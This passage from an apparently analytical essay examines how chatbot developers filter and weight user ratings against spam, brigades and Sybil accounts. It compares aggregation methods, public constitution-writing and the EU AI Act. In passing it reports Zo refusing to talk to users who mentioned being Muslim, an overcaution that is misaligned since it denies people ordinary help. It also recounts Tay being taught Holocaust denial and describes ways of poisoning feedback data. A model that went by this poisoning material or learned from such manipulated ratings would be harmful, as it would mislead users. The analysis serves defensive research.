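But these scores don't show which model each group would prefer. If Black users preferred the model trained on Black raters' judgments, its lower score for emotional awareness would mainly reflect a flaw in the measure.

A developer could test the third claim directly by training one model with a filter and one without, then asking members of the affected group to compare the answers without knowing which model produced them. Without such a result, the claim that filtering live ratings makes a chatbot worse for minorities is a reasonable suspicion, and each step in the argument for it has been only partly tested.

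### A method that allows groups to disagree

Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to remove spam while keeping disagreement between groups. It changes one part of MACE. Instead of assuming a single true label for each item, it assumes one for each group, so the chance that rater $j$ from group $g$ gives item $i$ the label $k$ is

$$\theta_j\,[k=t_{ig}]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

Here $t_{ig}$ is the item's true label for that group. The rest is the same as in MACE, with $\theta_j$ as the chance that the rater is trying.

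Suppose sixteen hearing people call a remark safe and four deaf people call it unsafe. MACE infers a single true label, probably "safe", and treats the four dissenting ratings as evidence of spamming. After many such remarks, it will rate deaf people as less reliable on every subject. NUTMEG can infer a separate label for each group, so their disagreement doesn't lower anyone's reliability estimate.

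Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, and 500 items with five ratings each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, five older methods, including majority voting and MACE, still found the majority's opinion but increasingly got the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its trust scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

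The method is less accurate for very small groups. With five ratings per item, it recovered the minority's opinion 92% of the time when the minority was 30% of raters. When the minority was 10%, it would have needed more than 15 ratings per item to do as well. Five raters picked at random will include nobody from a 10% group about 59% of the time, and then the method can only infer the group's opinion from other items. The method also tends to overestimate disagreement between groups that nearly always agree.

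In tests on real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on MACE's labels or on the raw ratings, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think this is because judgments of offensiveness in that dataset didn't follow the groups they had used. For example, some raters were offended by an encouraging remark that contained a swear word. NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they tried, so it still treats a person who disagrees with their own group as a spammer.

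A chatbot developer would also need to know which groups its users belong to. Asking users about their race or disability creates a privacy risk, which Ivey and colleagues acknowledge but consider smaller than the benefit. Attackers could also lie about which group they belong to. If 40 deaf users rated a remark and 100 Sybil accounts claimed to be deaf, NUTMEG's estimate of deaf people's opinion could reflect the attacker's instead. The simulations didn't test this, since their spammers labelled items at random.

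Another approach is to infer the groups from the ratings. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree with one another, and reports better predictions than majority voting across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. This avoids asking for personal data, and a deaf user might be grouped with hearing people who share her view. But members of a brigade also agree with one another, and might form their own cluster.

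### Minorities are also exposed when nobody filters

Supporters of filtering can reply that minorities suffer from unfiltered feedback too. Tay's users got it to deny the Holocaust, and trolls who want to make a chatbot offensive often target minorities. Careless ratings also do damage. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's opinions fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%.

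Planted ratings can also outnumber honest ones more easily on subjects that matter mainly to a small group, because often few honest people rate those subjects.

This is a good argument for some defence, but not for a filter based on agreement. Suppose 60 hostile accounts and 40 deaf users rate answers about deafness. The hostile accounts are the majority, so a filter that trusts the majority would remove the deaf users' ratings and keep the hostile ones. A crude defence can also shut out the people it should protect, as Zo did when it refused to talk to users who mentioned being Muslim. On subjects that few people rate, the developer needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on which group is larger.

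## Who sets the standard of trust

A filter has to compare ratings with something, and somebody has to choose what. Critics can argue that this choice gives the developer a lasting advantage over its users, even if it runs the filter honestly. The entrenchment argument has four premises:

1. Every filter or trust weight needs a reference standard.
2. The developer chooses that standard.
3. Ratings that contradict the standard lose weight.
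4. If the standard is wrong, the ratings that could correct it are the ones that contradict it.

It follows that user feedback can refine the developer's view but can hardly ever overturn it.

The third premise is true of only some standards. A classifier that predicts which answers are good reduces a rater's weight whenever the rater disagrees with it, while a check that 100 accounts belong to 100 different people doesn't reduce anyone's weight because of their opinion. The fourth premise leaves out other ways to object, such as complaining in words, as the people who wanted GPT-4o back did in August 2025. The argument is therefore strongest when a developer judges raters by their opinions and looks at little besides their clicks.

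### A majority of 60 to 40

Suppose tenants ask a chatbot about disputes with their landlords. Answer A gives direct advice, and answer B tells them to see a lawyer. Of 100 users who compare the two, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. The developer's reference standard is a classifier that has learned from the company's own lawyers, and it gives A a 30% chance of being the better answer. The developer weights each rating by the classifier's confidence in the option it favours, so a vote for A counts as 0.3 and a vote for B as 0.7. A's share of the total weight is

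$$\frac{60\times0.3}{60\times0.3+40\times0.7}=\frac{18}{46}\approx 39\%$$

The users' majority for A has become a majority for B.

If the classifier never changes, the same ratings will give 39% every time. Users can still win, but they need a larger majority. When the classifier gives A a probability of $r$, A wins only if more than $1-r$ of users prefer it, which is 70% in this example and would be 90% if $r$ were 0.1. The developer is a little like the fixed voter whom a strategyproof voting rule must always obey, except that a large enough majority can outvote the developer.

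The developer might instead retrain the classifier after each round, so that its estimate for A equals A's share in that round's result. Each round then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 60/40, or 1.5.

| Round | A's share with a fixed classifier | A's share with a retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 49% |
| 3 | 39% | 59% |
| 5 | 39% | 76% |
| 10 | 39% | 96% |
| 14 | 39% | 99% |

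By round 14 the people who prefer B have almost no influence, although they are still 40 of the 100 users. Retraining the classifier entrenches the majority's view because each round counts the same disagreement as new evidence. The fixed classifier entrenches the developer's view instead.

Neither design settles at the true figure of 60%. A classifier that gave A exactly 60% would raise A's share to 69%, because the majority's preference would count once in the ratings and again in the weights. Only a classifier that gave A and B 50% each would leave the result at 60%, and it would weight all ratings equally.

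Real methods have similar tendencies but are less extreme. Dawid and Skene's method usually starts from the majority's rating. Ju and colleagues used an existing safety classifier to judge BlenderBot 3's users, and in their simulations they trained a new one on the users' own labels.

The tenants know better than the lawyers whether they would rather have direct advice. The weights would be easier to defend if A and B made conflicting claims about how much notice a landlord must give, because sixty tenants can all be wrong about that and a lawyer can look it up.

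### The case for the developer's authority

Legal responsibility is one reason someone who accepts the entrenchment argument might still want the developer to set the standard. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaks the EU's bans on practices such as manipulative techniques can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a manipulative answer faces no fine. It would be unfair to punish a company for its chatbot's answers and also deny it the power to stop them. This justifies giving the company a veto over unlawful answers, but it doesn't help the company choose between two lawful ones.

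Expertise is another reason to let the developer set the standard. A developer can hire pharmacists to check drug doses, and it can see patterns across millions of conversations that no single user can. A few testers doubted the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and their judgment proved sounder than the favourable ratings. But expertise covers only particular subjects, and a pharmacist has no special knowledge of how blunt a stranger wants the chatbot to be.

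Consistency is harder to get from ratings, because majorities can support rules that conflict. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and its users form three equal groups:

- The first group wants it to list every side effect and explain each one, however long that takes.
- The second wants a short answer that lists every side effect without explanations.
- The third wants a short answer that explains only the most important side effects.

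Two thirds of users want the answer to list every side effect, two thirds want it to explain each one it lists, and two thirds want it to be short. No answer can satisfy all three majorities, although each group's wishes are consistent. Somebody has to decide which demand to relax. The developer is an obvious candidate, but a panel of users could also decide.

Finally, a developer has to be able to refuse some requests that most users support. If 60% of users wanted help turning away tenants of a particular religion, the developer should refuse, and its reason would have to come from outside the ratings. But the same power lets it refuse harmless requests that it finds embarrassing or unprofitable.

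These reasons make a good case for letting the developer rule out certain answers, but a much weaker one for discounting every rating that doesn't match the developer's taste, as the classifier in the tenants' example does.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

A legislature can take part of the decision away from the developer. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out two relevant duties in the AI Act. Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the law calls a feedback loop. Systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (attacks that manipulate the training data).

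A careless attempt to meet the second duty could make the first harder to meet. Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' ratings of its rankings. The software already favours men, so recruiters mostly see men near the top, and it learns about few women from their ratings. If the company then treats recruiters who often disagree with the rankings as possible attackers, it removes the ratings most likely to correct the bias. The filter might block some poisoned data while strengthening the feedback loop.

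It is also unclear whether the rule on third parties covers a brigade. Its members may be ordinary customers using the rating button as the company intended, so they are authorised to click it and don't exploit any flaw in the software. A lawyer could answer that they are still trying to manipulate the training data. The text doesn't specify whose ratings should count or who should choose the reference standard.

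Both duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to Legal 500, these include AI for recruitment, credit decisions, education and law enforcement, where the duties begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, they begin on 2 August 2028. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because millions of people use it, so Article 15 won't cover most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

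Systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The rules treat systems used by public authorities separately. A company that retrains a system on ratings every few weeks may find it hard to say when the system's design has changed significantly.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal difficulties and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them, and that the law will presume a company compliant if it follows the official standards. The people who write those standards, as well as the developers who build the defences, will therefore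 have a say in what counts as a reasonable defence against poisoned data.

### Whether knowledge should earn extra weight

Trust weights resemble epistocracy, an old proposal for rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving extra votes to citizens who pass a test of political knowledge. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends it in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing electorates to juries. A defendant has a right to a jury that listens to the evidence and understands it, because its verdict can take away the defendant's freedom. An electorate also imposes its decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan thinks those people have a similar right to a competent electorate.

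For chatbots, the argument would be that users shouldn't have to put up with a model that ignorant raters have made worse. The argument is weaker here because a chatbot, unlike a government, can't imprison anyone, and most users can switch to another. But weighting ratings takes less from people than weighting votes does, so it may also need less justification.

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), objects that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what I should eat without having any authority over my meals. Estlund's demographic objection is that the people who pass a competence test may also share some bias that makes their decisions worse, which could cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. A government could correct for race, class and any other characteristic it had recorded, but not for one that nobody had thought to measure.

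One of Brennan's replies is that people mostly vote for what they believe is good for the country rather than for their own interests. So a group with fewer votes needn't lose out, especially if its less informed members don't know which policies would help them. This reply works poorly for ratings. A thumbs-up usually means the answer suited the person who clicked, and a deaf user doesn't need to pass a test to know that a remark about deaf people is insulting.

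Brennan has also proposed using statistics to estimate what the public would want if it were better informed. Everyone states their preferences, takes a test of basic facts and gives their demographic details. Analysts then estimate how the same population, with its demographic mix unchanged, would have answered if everyone had passed the test.

A simplified example with ratings shows what weighting can and can't correct. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are native English speakers and 20 are not. If 40 of the first group and four of the second pass a test, non-native speakers fall from 20% of the raters to 9%. The developer can restore their 20% share by counting each of the four 2.5 times. But Estlund's worry still applies, because those four may differ from the 16 who failed. They might all have studied abroad, for example, and like long formal answers that the others find hard to follow. The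 weighted total would then include the right share of non-native speakers but leave out the views of most of them.

Equal weights have hidden biases too, because the people who choose to give feedback aren't a random sample of users. Neither equal weighting nor weighting by competence can assume representative raters, so the choice between them should depend on the subject. A pharmacology test measures relevant knowledge when raters judge whether two drugs are safe together, and the developer can check the answer independently. But it is hard to say what a competence test would measure when raters judge whether an answer was respectful.

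### Two chatbots withdrawn in China

An episode from 2017 makes the developer's authority look less attractive. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) relays a Financial Times report that Tencent, the Chinese social media company, had taken two chatbots offline. Microsoft's Xiaoice, under the name XiaoBing, had said that its "China dream is to go to America". Turing Robot's BabyQ had answered no when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

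Neither Tencent nor Microsoft could be reached for comment, so the political motive is an inference from the answers and the timing. Nobody has shown that users taught the chatbots these answers, which could also have come from the training text or from pranksters.

If the answers did come from users, though, the case would look a lot like Tay's. In both, the public taught a chatbot something a company found unacceptable, and the company withdrew the chatbot. Most people think Microsoft was right to withdraw Tay, but many of them would object to withdrawing a chatbot for saying it didn't love a political party.

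The cases differ in the content of the answers. Tay posted abuse and Holocaust denial, while BabyQ declined to praise those in power. Legal responsibility can't explain the difference, since a company in China may face severe penalties for political content. Consistency can't explain it either, because a censor can be consistent. So a defence of developer authority can't rest only on the fact that somebody must set a standard. It also has to include some view about which standards are acceptable.

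A fixed standard would also hide how many users disagreed with it. If a classifier gave the answer "no" a 1% chance of being acceptable, more than 99% of raters would have to prefer that answer for it to win. A filter that removed people who often disagreed with the classifier would remove critics of the party along with trolls.

Open feedback might not have saved the chatbots either, because most users may have disliked the answers or been afraid to approve of them from identifiable accounts.

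### Letting the public write the principles

A developer could ask a cross-section of the public to set the standard, rather than setting it alone or leaving it to the loudest users. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with 1,002 American adults in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Their method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares pairs of answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model's choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that people can read and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

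The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. It left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because they had caused problems with the data in a trial run. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After at least 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

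The researchers sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying its support in each group $g$:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_g P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' levels of support together. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller has 77% support overall but scores 0.38. A statement with 72% support in both scores 0.52 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it. The actual cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

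*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects a minority large enough to form one of the two groups, since that group can block a statement. But if 30 deaf participants were scattered across both groups, they couldn't block a statement or get one adopted without help from hearing people. Here they would have had some help, because under the finished constitution, answers should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution didn't specifically mention.

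About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity more and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, from disability to race, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and language. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred the other model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

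The models also behaved differently on contested subjects. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model was more likely than the other to decline to answer political opinion questions. These differences fit the public's emphasis on objectivity, but the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

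Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project still made many decisions that shaped the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Moderation reduced the 1,127 statements to 275, partly by removing duplicates and nonsense. "The AI should report illegal activity" was also removed, because changing the constitution wouldn't give a model that ability. The researchers set the cut-off for inclusion to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

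Huang and colleagues describe these choices openly and published their data, so outsiders can redo the selection with different rules. This gives the public a check on the developer but not control, because the participants didn't vote on the finished constitution or decide whether Anthropic would use it in a product. Both models also used the same human ratings for helpfulness, so the public set only part of the standard.

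### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers for each prompt and explained their choices. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

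OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of public support for the rules, because OpenAI chose the prompts and had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data.

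Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an AI model did the same in a separate procedure. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company had said it would be less likely to change its highest-level rules.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives examples of what OpenAI adopted and what it did not. OpenAI clarified that the chatbot may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

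This is close to what the entrenchment argument predicts. Public input improved the wording of a rule that OpenAI already accepted, but OpenAI kept its position when the public challenged a rule that the company considered important. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the final decision stayed with the company.

OpenAI's refusal may still have been right. Participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, so, like users who click on single answers, they had little reason to consider the harm that personalised political messages could do on a large scale. OpenAI could have explained this risk and asked them again, but it didn't. It also didn't show them the proposed changes, and it admits that it may have misinterpreted their views. As a result, nobody knows whether the participants disagreed with OpenAI's reason or hadn't considered it.

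### Criteria that outsiders can inspect

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a successor to the same study, published the criteria that participants had used to judge the answers. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own. On a question about universal basic income, for example, participants wanted the chatbot to cite real trials and not to imply that poor people are lazy. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

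The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while the core version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

To test the criteria, they asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores agreed with the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. They therefore predict a crowd's preferences much better than a particular person's.

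The scoring rule for the full version also shows how a technical choice can shift influence. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. Many people could rate the researchers' ready-made criteria, but a criterion added by a participant was rated only by that participant. At equal average ratings, the researchers' criteria therefore count for more. This has a sensible reason, since one person's rating is weak evidence of what a crowd wants, but showing the new criteria to other participants might have been fairer.

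Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a diagnosis, not a training target. They write that a higher score isn't always better, because the crowd's criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders see where a model departs from what the participants wanted. They can also remove a criterion they reject and check whether the models' ranking changes. But publishing the criteria doesn't oblige OpenAI to change the model or explain why it hasn't.

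## Designs between open and closed feedback

A developer can choose a design between counting every rating equally and discarding the ones it distrusts. It can limit each person's influence, check that raters are separate people, count groups separately, or reward agreement between people who usually disagree. It can also let a rating change only the rater's own assistant, or have people review changes before training. Some of these designs have run for years on public platforms, mostly to judge fact-checking notes and videos. Others are still theorems or proposals.

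These designs can be compared using the grammar example, in which 900 accounts liked the correction of "needs washed" and 100 disliked it. The score should be 0.8 if the 100 are dialect speakers and 1 if they all belong to the seller of the rival grammar checker.

### Limits on each account's influence

When rating is voluntary, a few people do most of it. One example is Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) studied 212.9 million of its ratings and found a Gini coefficient of 0.718, where 0 means everyone rates equally often and 1 means one person gives all the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) concludes that unequal participation strongly affects the system. A cap on ratings per account would reduce the inequality but would also lose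 some of the work of careful, dedicated raters.

Such a cap doesn't limit what a single rating can do on a subject that nobody else has rated. If the only rater is hostile, both the average and the median equal that person's rating. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore require that removing any one voter changes any score by at most a chosen amount $L$. It follows that $F$ hostile voters can move a score by at most $F\times L$. One of their rules with this property is an adjusted median, which picks the score $z$ that minimises

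$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n|z-\theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s rating. The sum alone would give the ordinary median, and the first term pulls the result towards zero. For ratings of +1 and −1, the score works out as $L$ times the number of thumbs-up minus the number of thumbs-down, and it stops at 1 or −1. With $L=0.01$, a single thumbs-down gives a score of −0.01, and an attacker needs 100 unopposed accounts to reach −1. This protects obscure subjects, where attackers may be the only raters, but it gives an honest expert who rates alone just as little influence.

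In the grammar example, thumbs-up outnumber thumbs-down by 800, so the adjusted median is 1. Allouah and colleagues also offer a capped average, which equals the ordinary average once enough people have rated. For ratings between −1 and 1 and $L=0.01$, 800 raters are enough, so the capped average is 0.8. Both rules limit each account's influence, but in this example the adjusted median ignores the 100 accounts and the capped average counts them in full, regardless of who they are.

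A tighter cap needs more raters. Allouah and colleagues' full method, which also allows for some voters being more generous than others, is sure to recover a unanimous opinion if each item has more than

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest gap}}\right)^2$$

raters. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and $L=0.1$, that is 1,280 raters per item. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In tests with 150 simulated voters, the capped version withstood hostile voters better than an uncapped one and lost only a little accuracy without them. The honest voters in these tests all agreed apart from how they used the scale, so the tests can't show what the method does to a sincere minority.

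A cap on each account also fails if one person can open 100 accounts. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has used trust scores to deal with this since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. A user with an email address at an approved domain, such as the World Health Organization's, gets a trust score of 1. A free address that anyone can create earns no trust, but trusted users can vouch for other people. If a fully trusted user vouches for one unknown person, that person's trust rises to 0.13. Vouching for 100 people gives each less than 0.01. Even if those 100 then vouch for one another, one fully trusted user's vouches can add at most 4 to the total trust of all users.

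Tournesol also gives untrusted users some influence. On each video, their combined extra weight can be up to 2 plus 10% of the trusted weight. If 40 fully trusted users have rated a video, 100 unknown accounts share a weight of 6, or 0.06 each. If 900 fully trusted users have rated it, the same 100 accounts share a weight of 92, or 0.92 each. The rule therefore greatly limits attackers who outnumber trusted users, but does little to limit 100 accounts among 1,000.

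People who lack an approved email address and know no trusted user have the least influence, and everyone's influence depends on which email domains Tournesol approves. Tournesol also halves the weight of ratings that users keep private, because outsiders can't audit them. Someone who would face retaliation for publicly endorsing a video that criticises their employer must either take that risk or accept the lower weight.

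### The pessimistic median

A cap limits what a rater gains by exaggerating, but exaggeration may still pay. As explained earlier, a training method that removes this incentive completely can perform very badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that nearly removes it, under extra assumptions. The pessimistic median works as follows:

1. Give each rater a set of $n$ pairs of responses and record which response they prefer in each pair.
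2. From these choices, estimate how much the rater cares about each feature of a response, such as warmth or brevity.
3. Work out a range of values around each estimate that is likely to contain the value behind the rater's choices.
4. Take the median across raters for each feature. Since each rater's value is a range, the median is also a range.
5. Score every possible model using the medians in that range that are least favourable to it, and choose the model with the highest score.

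Suppose three raters' estimated weights on warmth are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, each uncertain by 0.1, so the median lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The method adds 0.3 to a model's score for each unit by which it is warmer and subtracts 0.5 for each unit by which it is colder. If the third rater pretends to have a weight of 5, the median stays in the same range and the scores do not change.

The estimates contain errors, so a small lie can sometimes pay. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is at most

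$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number of raters. The quantity $\kappa_i$ is large if rater $i$'s comparisons give little information about some of the models that training could produce. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves this limit.

The method also has to produce a good model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that its average satisfaction falls short of the best possible by at most

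$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first term shrinks as more raters join, but the second grows. To keep the second term steady when the number of raters doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons, which is eight times as many in total. This suits a small panel that does a lot of work better than millions of users who each click once or twice.

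The proofs also assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, that the raters represent the population, and that training can change each feature independently. The last assumption failed in the earlier example of Ann and Bob, where the briefer answer was also less warm. The developer must also choose the pairs, whereas chatbot users rate answers to their own questions.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more people join, which happens if opinions spread evenly on both sides of the average. But when a sincere minority disagrees with everyone else, this median, like an ordinary one, stays near the majority's view however many people take part. Raters must also trust the developer's list of features, since nobody can express a preference about dialect if the list omits it.

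Developers can also discourage exaggeration by not letting raters express how strongly they feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that if raters can misreport only which response they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it, ordinary preference tuning approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue separately. The match is close when raters are decisive about every question. But without information about strength, the developer can't tell a mild dislike from a serious objection.

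The median can also lose accuracy when every rater is honest. Suppose customers always prefer the first of two responses, and three raters put the chance of this at 100%, 60% and 50%. The median stays at 60% however often the first rater is right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that this kind of loss can persist over time, because the median can't give full weight to the most accurate rater.

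### One person, one voice

To limit ratings per person instead of per account, a developer needs to know which accounts belong to the same person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to show online services that they are human without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such a system, describes three parties: the user, the issuer and the service. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, in some systems by scanning their iris. The user can then send the service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold a valid credential and reveals nothing else.

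To stop someone rating the same answer twice, the chatbot would also need to detect when a credential is reused. The proof could include a code that stays the same each time the person uses that chatbot but can't be matched to their activity elsewhere.

The design stops Sybil accounts. In the grammar example, it would reduce the seller's 100 accounts to one, and the score would be (900 − 1)/901, or 0.998. If 100 dialect speakers with credentials objected, the score would still be 0.8. The design doesn't stop brigades, because 100 real people hired by the seller would each have a valid credential and would bring the score back to 0.8. People could also rent out their credentials.

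Requiring a credential would exclude people who can't get one or don't want one, perhaps because they have no identity documents or distrust iris scanners. Excluding them can change the result. Suppose 900 people give a rating of +1 and 100 dialect speakers give −1, for an average score of 0.8. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the dialect speakers had no credential, the score would rise to (810 − 60)/870, or 0.86, even though nobody had changed their mind.

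The privacy risk depends on how a personhood credential is designed. A person whose iris scan leaks can't replace the iris, and a code that links all of someone's ratings also links the attached conversations, which may mention a name or an illness. Users and developers must also trust the issuer. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and its Sybil accounts would look more reliable than ordinary ones. Personhood credentials are still a proposal for chatbot ratings, and nobody has shown how many users would accept them.

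### Separate counts for each group

A minority can lose every vote even if all raters are real. One remedy is to decide in advance how much say each group should have. NUTMEG provides information for this by estimating each group's opinion separately, but designers must still decide how to combine the opinions.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer assign seats on an imaginary jury to different groups of people. Their system learns from examples labelled by members of these groups to predict how each person would judge a new one. It then fills each seat with a random member of the assigned group, predicts the jurors' votes and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages.

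Suppose a jury has 12 seats and the developer gives three to dialect speakers. In the grammar example, the nine other jurors approve of the correction and the three object, so the score is (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5. With six seats for dialect speakers, the score would be 0. An attacker can't add seats by opening more accounts, but can take one of the three by passing as a dialect speaker. The jurors' votes are predictions, which may be inaccurate for people who have given few ratings.

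Inviting people at random is a simpler defence against organised groups. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and invites 1,000 of them to judge the correction. If a tenth of users speak the dialect and everyone replies, about 100 of the panel will object and the score will be close to 0.8. The seller's 100 accounts are only 0.01% of users, so a panel will usually include none of them. A brigade of 100 real people is just as unlikely to be included, because nobody can volunteer for the panel, so random invitation is one of the few defences that work against both.

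A random panel includes very few people from a small group. If 0.2% of users are deaf, a panel of 1,000 will include about two deaf people. The developer could instead invite 100 deaf users and count each as a fiftieth of a person in the overall total. This would measure their opinion much more accurately without changing their share of the vote. Invited users can still decline, and the developer still chooses the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked panels about their chatbots' rules, but replacing open ratings with invited panels remains a proposal.

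A stronger protection is to choose the model with the highest satisfaction in its worst-served group. Suppose 10% of users speak a dialect. If the model always corrects the dialect, satisfaction is 0.2 among dialect speakers and 1 among everyone else. If it asks first, satisfaction is 0.8 in both groups. Correcting has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.8, but this rule selects asking first because its worst-served group scores 0.8 rather than 0.2.

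The same rule gives great power to anyone who can pose as a group. Suppose the seller's accounts rate their satisfaction at 0 for both options and 0.5 for a poor third option, which most users rate at 0.3. The third option wins because its lowest score is 0.3, while the lowest score for each of the others is 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF, a published method that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-served people, is not strategyproof.

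All these methods also need a list of groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being deaf or living in a city, produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of raters in the grammar example. A developer must therefore decide which differences matter, and people whose group isn't on the list get no protection. Impostors are as much of a problem here as for NUTMEG, and dialect speakers have no document that proves they speak the dialect.

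*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that changing who takes part doesn't by itself correct faults in how a method combines preferences. Even when the groups are well chosen, averaging their preferences can hide one that is rare but important. The survey favours writing the voting rule directly into the training objective so that people can inspect the developer's choice.

### Agreement across divided groups

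Community Notes gives the most weight to approval from people who usually disagree. It learns who disagrees with whom from past ratings, then models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is the user's generosity, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a mostly left-right political scale. The term $f_u f_n$ can explain a note's support from one side but not from both, so $i_n$ rises when both sides like the note. The simplified rule is that X publishes a note if $i_n$ exceeds 0.4 and $f_n$ is near the centre. A chatbot developer could similarly use $i_n$ as a reward for answers.

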